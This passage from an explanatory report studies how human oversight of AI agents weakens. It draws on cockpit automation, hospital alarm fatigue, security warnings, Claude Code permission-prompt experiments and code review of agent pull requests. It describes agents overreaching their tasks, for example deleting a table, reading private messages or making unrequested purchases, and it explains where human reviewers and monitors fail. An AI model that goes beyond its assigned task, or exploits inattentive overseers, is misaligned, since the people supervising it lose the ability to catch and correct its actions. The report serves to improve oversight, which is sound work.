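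The researchers also asked the pilots which annunciations would appear during take-off. Of the two that matter most, one shows that the autothrottle is setting take-off thrust and the other shows that the pilot can now override it. Five pilots named both, twelve named one, and three named neither. Only one of the 20 could predict the whole sequence. These messages appear in the same order on every take-off with the autothrottle engaged, and the pilots had time to think.

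These gaps in knowledge affect what pilots notice, because pilots don't watch the annunciator continuously. According to Sarter and Woods, pilots have to predict when a change is due and look at the right indication at the right time. A pilot who doesn't know that a change is coming has no particular reason to look.

Later in the flight, Sarter and Woods removed the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Two indications disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing an indication may be a poor way to signal a fault. They observed these delays but did not time the responses precisely.

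Experience helped with routine work. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage the mode that would act on a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience helped much less with unusual events, which pilots rarely encounter in service and so rarely learn from. Some pilots were surprised by their own ignorance, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." A few could explain the active modes in the debriefing but had not used this knowledge when they needed it.

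The study was small and mainly tested what the pilots knew and could predict. It did not record where they looked. The researchers' questions may even have helped the pilots by directing their attention to the automation in a way that an ordinary flight would not.

### Where pilots look

Eye tracking comes closer to measuring whether anyone reads the display. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, describes an experiment by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded where they looked, then took a test of how well they understood the automation. At three points in the flight, the experimenters artificially changed a mode on the annunciator to see whether the pilot would notice. An agent study could similarly insert a false step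 message and count how many users object.

The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as airspeed and altitude, far more than at the automation's modes. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the automation made by itself. Other eye-tracking research has found that flight crews monitor the autopilot in various ways and rely little on the annunciator. AeroSafety World (2008) reported Boeing research in which pilots failed to detect 30–40% of mode changes, despite the temporary green box.

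That figure does not mean that 30–40% of mode changes put an aircraft at risk, because many are routine and a pilot who misses one may still see from the instruments that the aircraft is behaving correctly. Looking at airspeed first is sensible because it shows whether the automation is working. Someone supervising a browser agent could likewise ignore the messages, watch the shopping cart and still catch a missing item. The annunciator matters most when a mode change has not yet affected the flight, as in the 40 seconds or so at San Francisco when the aircraft was still slowing towards its target speed. By the time the problem showed in the airspeed, the crew had much less time to act.

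Eye tracking can also overstate how much pilots take in. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a pilot can look at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. People can also know about information they did not look at directly. A pilot may spend plenty of time looking at the annunciator over a whole flight and still miss the one change that matters. Mumaw and Billman give the example of whether a pilot looked at the autothrottle mode after the autothrottle changed to HOLD and stopped managing airspeed.

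*Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) tested whether pilots would look more often if a green border appeared around the flight parameter that a mode change affects, such as airspeed. It reported that they did, and that they had better situation awareness. The border appears where pilots already look and shows them what the change will affect. But looking more often does not prove that pilots would catch more wrong modes.

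Barshi, writing in the safety magazine *HindSight*, traces discussions of "automation surprises" from the 1980s to 2024 and says that aviation still struggles with the supervisory role. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, draws on a review of research and official guidance and on focus groups with twelve aviation professionals. Sarter found that everyone agrees monitoring should improve, but that the guidance tends to describe the desired result without explaining how pilots can achieve it.

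Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) argue in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* that monitoring is "sense-making, not scanning". In their account, pilots maintain a mental picture of the current situation, use it to work out what they need to know, and look for the answers. Training pilots to look at the annunciator every few seconds would do little for those who did not know what to expect there. This account fits the San Francisco and simulator evidence better than the idea that pilots are simply careless.

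### When people do the announcing

Airlines also require pilots to say certain things aloud. For example, a pilot who changes a mode announces it, and the other pilot checks and replies. Japanese railway workers go further with "pointing and calling", in which they point at a signal or gauge and say its state aloud. In both practices, people have to find the information and put it into words themselves, which they don't have to do when they read a machine's message. A call-out also gives a second person a chance to object.

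The NTSB's *Operational Factors* presentation on flight 214 notes that the trainee did not call out the switch to the autopilot's flight level change mode, and that neither pilot made the call-outs due at 500 feet. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) urged Asiana, among other remedies, to reinforce call-outs for changes to the autopilot's settings. An announcement could plausibly have made the instructor look up from the flaps and notice that the target altitude was above the aircraft, but the accident doesn't show that it would have.

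Other call-outs in the same approach had mixed results. The observer said "sink rate" three times as the aircraft descended too fast. The pilots were slow to respond, but they did, and the descent slowed. Near the end, the instructor said "it's low", and the trainee apparently took this to be about altitude and raised the nose, which reduced the airspeed further. About 30 seconds before impact, the instructor said the aircraft was on the correct path, which was true then, and the trainee replied "check". Neither mentioned the falling airspeed or the idle engines. Call-outs help only if people choose the right thing to say, and a habitual "check" may not mean that the listener has thought about what was said.

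A second pilot may also add less protection than expected. If two pilots each missed 35% of mode changes independently, they would both miss only about 12% of them. But Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews and found that the monitoring pilot tended to look at the same things as the flying pilot, instead of covering what the flying pilot wasn't looking at. Pilots who look at the same things at the same time will tend to miss the same things. Two people who supervise an agent by reading the same messages could have the same problem.

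### How far the comparison with agents goes

Agents can have modes in the strict sense. Suppose a coding tool has one setting in which the agent only proposes changes and another in which it makes them. A user who believes the agent will only propose changes types "remove the old customer table", and the agent deletes the table. A small label naming the current setting would, like HOLD, be correct, always visible and easy to miss.

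Most agent narration is open-ended prose about steps the agent chooses as it goes, whereas pilots learn a fixed set of codes that always appear in the same place. One clear advantage of prose is that it can include a state's consequence as well as its name. The trainee would have learned much more from "The autothrottle is no longer controlling your speed" than from HOLD. An agent can similarly write "this command will delete live customer records", which a user can understand without knowing how the database is configured. Better wording could therefore help with the comprehension failures found in the cockpit studies.

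Narration in prose would do less to help users notice messages. Pilots can read the annunciator's short codes at a glance, while prose takes longer to read, and the important sentence may look like all the others. Users also have less basis for predicting the next message. A trained pilot can learn that a certain message is due at 64 knots, but a user can't look up in a manual what an agent will write at its twelfth step. Showing the agent's plan in advance could give users some idea of what to expect, especially if the software marked where the agent departed from it.

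The detection rates from cockpits can't be used to estimate how often users will notice an AI agent's reports. Pilots have extensive training and a duty to monitor, which should make them better at noticing reports than ordinary users. But they also have to keep flying the aircraft while they think, and some of the worst failures happened when they were busiest. An agent's user may have nothing urgent to do, or may be in another window where the messages aren't visible. The software can also make an agent wait before an irreversible step, an option the crew of flight 214 did not have.

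## What repeated messages do to attention

Pilots missed changes on the annunciator partly because they did not know when to look. An agent's user may also have seen hundreds of messages with nothing of interest by the time the agent mentions a mistake, and people tend to respond less to a signal after many similar ones. Hospitals call this "alarm fatigue", but the phrase covers at least four processes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

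### Four reasons to pass over a message

A user who has followed a coding agent for an hour might skip its 200th message, even when that message shows that the agent is editing the wrong file.

One explanation is habituation, which is automatic and depends more on how the messages look than on what they mean. Habituation is not a defect in itself. Temple University (2017), summarising research by the neuroscientist Brock Kirwan, notes that brains have no reason to devote their full resources to everything.

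The user's vigilance may also have dropped. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer step around a dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. After half an hour of watching for this rare event, they missed markedly more double steps, although these looked the same as before. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely prevented the decline.

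A third possibility is complacency. If the agent has made no mistakes all morning, the user may answer email and only glance at the panel. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

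Finally, the user may be discounting the messages rationally. If the first 199 contained nothing worth knowing, the next one probably contains nothing useful either, so even a rested and fully attentive person might skip it to save a few seconds.

| Process | What makes it worse | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Each repetition of a similar signal | A gap between signals, or a change in their appearance |
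| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching for something rare | Breaks and shorter watches |
| Complacency | A reliable system and other work to do | Fewer competing tasks, or experience of the system failing |
| Rational discounting | A low share of signals that lead to anything | A higher share of useful signals, or quicker checks |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents. Rotation should help with vigilance but would do little about discounting, because the replacement would soon learn that the messages are rarely worth reading. A new colour scheme might regain a habituated user's attention for a while but would not make the messages more useful. Several of these processes probably operate at once, and researchers cannot separate them using most data from real workplaces.

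### Alarms and reminders in hospitals

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of 2,558,760 alarms over 31 days from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

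Four nurse researchers then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of heart-rhythm disturbance and judged 88.8% of them false. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms independently, they agreed on 95%. One patient, whose heartbeat produced only a weak signal in most of the recordings, accounted for 5,725 of the alarms. Even if all of those were false, so were about 80% of the alarms from everyone else. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, which is usually fatal without treatment, were false, compared with 97% of those for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm.

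True alarms could also give nurses nothing to treat. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, the monitors correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 168 times. Only 12 of these episodes reached 30 seconds, when guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. An agent's message can likewise be accurate but give the overseer no reason to act.

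Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. They illustrate the consequences with a 2010 death in which a monitor repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarm, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) measured responses to reminders using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. The clinicians' software displayed reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination or a blood test, usually when they opened a patient's record. The median clinician accepted 19% of these reminders.

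Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. The acceptance rate was about 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (for example, 14% instead of 20%). It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. A clinician's number of patients or visits made no detectable difference.

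Ancker and colleagues investigated whether clinicians were overloaded with uninformative messages or had become desensitised by repeated exposure. If they were desensitised, they should accept a new reminder often at first, then less often over the following months. The researchers tracked six new reminders and found this pattern only in the one for flu vaccination. That decline was probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

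This result favours discounting over habituation, but not conclusively. Only the content of the six reminders was new. The median clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year in the same system, so clinicians may have fully habituated to the reminders' general appearance before any of the six arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which response rates to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

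Acceptance rates are also a poor measure of attention. When clinicians had overridden a reminder, they overrode its later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it at first. The repeated overrides could be reflexive, but a clinician who had a good reason to refuse the first reminder probably still had it when the reminder reappeared. In another study that Ancker and colleagues describe, pharmacists overrode 93% of drug-interaction alerts before their hospital discontinued irrelevant ones and 86% afterward. The rate could have fallen without any pharmacist paying closer attention, because the discontinued alerts were the ones they would have overridden.

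### Fewer alarms, but no evidence of safer patients

If excess alarms make staff miss emergencies, removing them should help patients. One children's hospital cut initial alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day, according to a 2020 study by Pater and colleagues, which the monitor manufacturer Philips summarised in *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026). Nurses were more satisfied and responded faster, but the number of emergency-team calls and transfers to intensive care did not change.

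The hospital removed two thirds of its notifications without visible harm, so they were probably doing little good. But safety did not visibly improve either, even though nurses could now give more attention to the remaining notifications.

Two reviews from 2026 find the same gap elsewhere. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) covers nine studies, most of them small projects at single hospitals. In one, adjusting the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15% removed up to 43% of the alarms that needed no action. In another, total alarms rose after nurses tailored the limits to each patient. Few of the studies measured patient outcomes, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that the results do not demonstrate safer care. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues,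 2026) found little direct evidence on whether quieter units help staff monitor patients.

*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue* describes a pilot project in one intensive care unit. New default settings and staff training significantly reduced the alarm rate, but the investigators judged these measures insufficient to make the alarm system safer.

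After more than a decade of work on alarm fatigue, there is little evidence that fewer alarms lead to better detection, although emergencies are so rare that small projects could easily miss a real benefit. Halving the number of messages an agent writes may therefore not help users catch more of its errors.

### Why a good flag is usually wrong

Suppose that a developer adds software to flag suspicious steps, so that the overseer doesn't have to read everything. An agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 5 are wrong. The flag catches 90% of the wrong steps and also goes off on 5% of the good ones:

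real flags: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

false flags: 0.05 × 995 = 49.75

share of flags that are real: 4.5 ÷ 54.25 = 8.3%.

The overseer sees about 54 flags, of which four or five are real. The detector is excellent, with a d′ of about 2.9, but good steps are 199 times as common as wrong ones, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than real ones.

A flag that raises the probability of an error from 0.5% to 8.3% can still be worth checking. If each check takes a minute, the overseer will spend about 12 minutes for every error found, which is worthwhile if the typical error would take longer than 12 minutes to fix. An overseer who discounts flags rationally makes this comparison, and so does not always ignore them.

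People seem to respond less to warnings when earlier ones have proved false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* appeared in 1984, told participants to expect something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, and then cancelled the threat. The participants showed weaker signs of fear at the next warning. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) had people work on a demanding task while alarms of differing reliability went off. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate roughly to the share of alarms that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. Most of the others responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

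With the flag above, an overseer who used probability matching would open 8% of the flags at random and catch only about 7% of the agent's errors. Probability matching is also hard to defend because if the flags all look alike and one is worth opening, so are the others.

The developer could make the flag stricter without improving the detector. With d′ still at 2.9, a threshold that flags only 0.28% of good steps would catch 56% of the wrong ones. The overseer would then see five or six flags per 1,000 steps, and half would be real. Someone who opens every flag would catch 56% of the errors instead of 90%, but someone who matches probabilities would open half of the flags and catch 28% instead of 7%. The better threshold therefore depends on how people respond to the flags, which the developer cannot learn from testing the detector alone.

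Other experiments have looked for the level of reliability below which an aid is no longer worth having. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which draws on a review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007), puts it at about 75%, or a d′ of 1.35. An aid at this level might catch 75% of problems and wrongly flag 25% of everything else. Below it, people may keep relying on the aid instead of learning to discount it, even though they would do better to ignore it.

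This 75% is not the share of flags that are real. The aid in the example is far above the threshold when measured by d′, yet 92% of its flags are false. Laboratory tasks also tend to present problems much more often than five times in a thousand, because an experiment needs enough of them to measure anything. If problems were rarer, a much higher share of an equally good aid's flags would be false.

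### Security warnings

Studies of computer security warnings can isolate habituation better than hospital records can, because researchers can change a warning's appearance while keeping its meaning fixed. A change of colour, for example, should not affect how a person responds if they are discounting the warning.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people repeated warnings while a scanner measured their brain activity. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after the second exposure and declined further with later ones. The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance with each exposure. People habituated to it much less, judging by both their brain activity and their mouse cursor movements.

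Because a single session in a scanner may not resemble ordinary use, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, followed participants over five days. The response to standard warnings weakened over the week, while the polymorphic design kept its advantage. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, reported that attention partly recovered between days, when people saw no warnings, but still declined overall. A user who returns to an agent in the morning may therefore read the first few messages more carefully than the last few of the night before, but less carefully than on the first day.

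Brain scans and eye movements show whether people process a warning, but not whether they act on it. Vance and colleagues tested behaviour in a three-week field experiment. Participants installed apps on their own Android phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. Adherence to the standard warnings fell substantially. Adherence to polymorphic warnings, which change in appearance, fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) says that the changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time.

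This is good evidence that habituation accounts for part of the loss, since the varied warnings carried the same information as the standard ones. It doesn't rule out the other processes, because adherence declined somewhat even with varied warnings. Three weeks is also too short to show whether people eventually habituate to the variation itself.

### When the messages report normal progress

Alarms and security warnings signal that something may be wrong, while most narration reports that the work is going normally. This difference could make the problem better or worse than the research above suggests.

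Repeated messages should make people stop reading sooner. At OpenAI's suggested minimum of one update every six steps, a run of 1,000 steps produces at least 160 messages. If five steps are wrong, at most five of those messages will be about an error as it happens. Even the monitors in Drew and colleagues' study gave nurses a higher proportion of alarms about real problems, for the six types of alarm the study checked.

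The closest evidence may come from messages that inform people without demanding a response. Ancker and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which people received public-health messages by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week reduced the odds that a recipient would remember what a message had said by 41%. If half of the recipients would otherwise remember a message, one more per week would reduce that to about 37%. The trial measured memory, not error detection, and agents write far more than a few messages a week, so the figure can't be applied directly to them. But the trial does show that additional informational messages can reduce recall even when messages are infrequent.

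However, ignoring narration might take less effort than ignoring an alarm. Nobody has to get up to silence a step message, and a user who finds the panel useless can look at the finished work instead. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from February 2026, some clinicians described less fatigue from alerts that they found useless. One explained, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". But this remark doesn't address what the clinician missed. An overseer who stops relying on narration will also be less annoyed by it, but it can no longer help them catch anything.

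Repeated routine messages may also make people pay less attention to other messages. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which participants frequently saw an ordinary notification and then, once, a security warning they had never seen before. Habituation to the notification carried over to the warning, so participants paid less attention to it and were less likely to obey it. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, which is why the researchers attribute it to generalisation rather than fatigue.

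A second paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings: How Non-Security-Related Notifications Diminish the Efficacy of Security Warnings*, supports this with two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It reports that warnings lost less of their effect when they looked different from notifications or required a different kind of response. In many agents' panels, "I'm about to overwrite the live database" looks the same as "I'm reading the configuration file". On this evidence, users who have learned to ignore the routine messages will partly ignore the serious one too. This is the best reason to doubt that ignoring narration does little harm.

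The cry-wolf experiments are less relevant because false alarms mainly reduce what automation researchers call compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds. They distinguish this from reliance, which is carrying on when the alarm is silent. "Tests passed, moving on" is more like a silent alarm, because it signals that no action is needed. If such messages keep turning out to be right, the overseer will rely on them more and probably become complacent. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people busy with other tasks missed far more of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Overseers would therefore check least when an agent is nearly always right, and would probably check more if they had recently caught it making a false claim.

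Complacency depends on what else the overseer is doing. Parasuraman and Manzey found it when people had other work to do at the same time, and most users delegate a task so that they can do something else. Someone whose only task is to watch the agent is more likely to suffer the decline in vigilance that Mackworth observed.

None of these experiments compared how often people read an agent's step messages on the first day and on the twentieth. Hospital data come close. About 85% of the alarms that Drew and colleagues recorded were silent text, which they included because nurses notice it on the monitor and have to decide whether to respond, but they did not record how often this happened. For AI agents, the available measurements mostly concern permission prompts, where users' clicks provide a record of what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

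## Permission prompts and code review: how scrutiny changes with repetition

A permission prompt should be harder to ignore than a step message, because the agent can't continue until someone answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to replace the prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file or running a command, except for a few commands the software recognised as safe. The user could approve the action, reject it, or approve it and tell the program not to ask again about similar actions.

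The user still has to read the prompt and notice what is wrong, and a click doesn't show whether they did. The prompt may also be less helpful than a plain sentence. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

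### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

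The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", a model that sees the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's own messages. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published counts give four combinations:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
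| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Weak reviewers can still be useful as a second check if they catch what the first check misses, but these testers mostly didn't. They rejected only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so using both checks would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation, complacency and rational discounting would all produce a decline like this. But repetition within the session explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had performed at the early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and still approved the other 874. Most testers were already failing to read or understand the prompts early in the session.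 Some may have learned to click through prompts in earlier work, but the experiment could not show this.

The decline also comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who saw it after 50 prompts first had to get through those 50, so the late group may contain more people who clicked quickly from the start. Testers also couldn't learn from a mistake, because the dangerous command appeared only once and had no consequences. A developer who approves a destructive command at work usually finds out, and is probably more careful for a while afterwards.

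With so many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. A bigger doubt is whether the testers behaved as developers do at work. They had less reason to read carefully because none of their own code was at risk, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment is strong evidence that people can miss a plainly dangerous command even when the agent stops and waits for them, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often professionals do so on their own systems.

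The experiment had no group without prompts, so it doesn't show how much the prompts added. Some people in such a group might have noticed the command in the agent's live messages and interrupted. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6% of the harmless commands too, it would be zero.

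Anthropic published these results a week before making auto mode the default for several subscription plans, in an article explaining why the change was safe, so an independent replication would be valuable. The classifier's 89% also depends on which commands the experiment used. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that an earlier version of the classifier let through 9 of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrote that it was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August experiment compared the classifier with typical reviewers, so it provides little evidence about how the classifier compares with careful ones.

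Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison has a different weakness, because users chose their own mode and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

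### What an approval rate leaves out

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic says most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes a rate this high as a sign that many users approve them by reflex.

Suppose that two reviewers each answer 1,000 prompts, 10 of which are dangerous. One rejects those 10 and 20 harmless ones that looked odd. The other rejects 30 prompts at random. Both approve 97%. The careful reviewer has caught every danger, while the random one catches

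30 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3

of them on average, and has about a 74% chance of catching none. Someone who performed like Anthropic's testers, catching one or two of the ten, would also reach 97% by rejecting 28 or 29 harmless prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

An approval rate therefore depends mainly on how many of the agent's requests are harmless. Anthropic had earlier reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code. The difference could reflect weaker scrutiny, but a better agent or a different mix of users could also explain it.

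The 97% rate also leaves out the prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, often one broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These choices are more direct evidence than the 97% rate that people find the prompts a burden. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) had a tiny sample, but 13 of its 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

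Professional users say they don't treat all requests alike. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners said they considered an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. How closely they looked also depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the work. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

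Users treat plans differently from single commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, they reject it 39% of the time. They are evidently willing to refuse, so deference to the agent can't fully explain the 97%. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. Plans also come up less often than commands, are written in words the user can follow, and usually appear while the request is still fresh in the user's mind.

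But plans may need changing more often than commands do. A user can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, whereas a command that lists the files in a folder leaves little room for preference. To tell how much of the gap comes from attention, researchers would need to know how many of the plans and commands were faulty.

### When bad requests are common

People do much better in experiments where bad requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and allowed 94.1% of the required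 ones, for a d′ of about 1.8.

One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved. Many people would welcome that call even though they hadn't asked for it. The participants blocked the other six actions 68% of the time.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of all requests were unsafe, some only because of earlier steps. In one example, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a report it built from raw invoice data that the user said must not leave the company. Twenty volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. They rejected 45% of the unsafe requests and 8% of the legitimate ones, for a d′ of about 1.3.

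Another 20 volunteers also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of the earlier steps. They rejected 67.5% of the unsafe requests and 12.5% of the legitimate ones, which raised d′ to about 1.6. Some apparent inattention may therefore be a lack of information. But reading the extra information increased the median decision time from 16 seconds to 39, and at that pace 100 prompts would take more than an hour.

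The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of bad requests, far less than in either of these studies. Bad requests were more frequent in the other two, which probably contributed to the gap, since someone who has just caught one has a reason to keep looking. Frequency can't account for the whole gap, because the participants, tasks and kinds of danger also differed. Anthropic's set-up is the most realistic of the three for ordinary coding, where prompts are many and dangerous commands are rare.

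Yan's experiment also gives a reason to doubt that seeing fewer prompts makes people more careful. Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They mostly chose "ask". They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which actions they saw, but it shows no sign that fewer prompts improved people's judgement.

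### Following the same reviewers for months

Researchers can study code review over longer periods than a single session, because the hosting site GitHub keeps a public record of each review and they can follow the same reviewers over time. An agent can submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared program. A reviewer can approve the change, request changes or only comment, and can attach comments to particular lines. Because the reviewer is checking finished work, code review is less like live narration than a permission prompt is.

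Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents between January and July 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and compared the earlier half with the later half:

| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

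Over time, 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change. When Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten stages of experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last. Inline comments per review fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79.

The delay is measured from when the agent submits the code, so it includes the time before the reviewer opens it, and a longer delay may not mean a more careful review. Yu and colleagues think that the reviewers had longer queues and spent less time actively inspecting each change. The longer queues are plausible, but nobody measured the inspection time.

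Approval rates rose only for agents' work, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, collected reviews of 6,618 pull requests written by people in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' work and 37.8% of the human work. By June, the rate for human work had dropped to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. The July rate for human work was lower still but rests on only 207 reviews. They describe approvals of human-written code as having no clear direction over the period, which seems safer than inferring a decline from such noisy monthly figures.

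### Habit or earned trust

A reviewer who approves more of an agent's code over time may have stopped checking it carefully, or may have learned that the code is usually good. Either would raise approval rates for code written by agents but not for code written by people.

The agents received updates during those seven months, so their code may well have improved. Developers may also have learned which tasks to give them. Projects that had bad experiences with agents probably stopped using them, so their reviewers had fewer chances to appear in the data as repeat reviewers. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, which they name as a crucial limitation. They did check that the changes weren't getting smaller. They also tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, and found that experience predicted approval better. But the median reviewer contributed only 17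 reviews, and experience and date increase together for each person, so this analysis can't rule out better code as the explanation.

Their main argument for habituation is that reviewers left fewer comments. They reason that reviewers who had merely gained trust would approve more often but inspect just as thoroughly. However, inline comments are often objections, and better code gives a reviewer less to object to. A rise in approvals would also lower the average number of comments by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that an approving review always carries 0.3 inline comments and any other review always carries 1.3. As approvals rise from 27.9% to 42.4%, the average falls from 1.02 comments to 0.88, a drop of 14%. That would be almost two thirds of the observed decline, with no change in how reviewers treat either kind of review.

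*Beyond Lexical Metrics* analyzed the content of 10,104 inline comments on four measures: variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of wording, references to specific code, and whether the comment proposed an action or asked a question. None of the four declined steadily as reviewers gained experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long at the start and 17.5 at the end. The paper also found that approvals rose, but this does not independently confirm the first study's result, because the two papers share two authors and use the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews.

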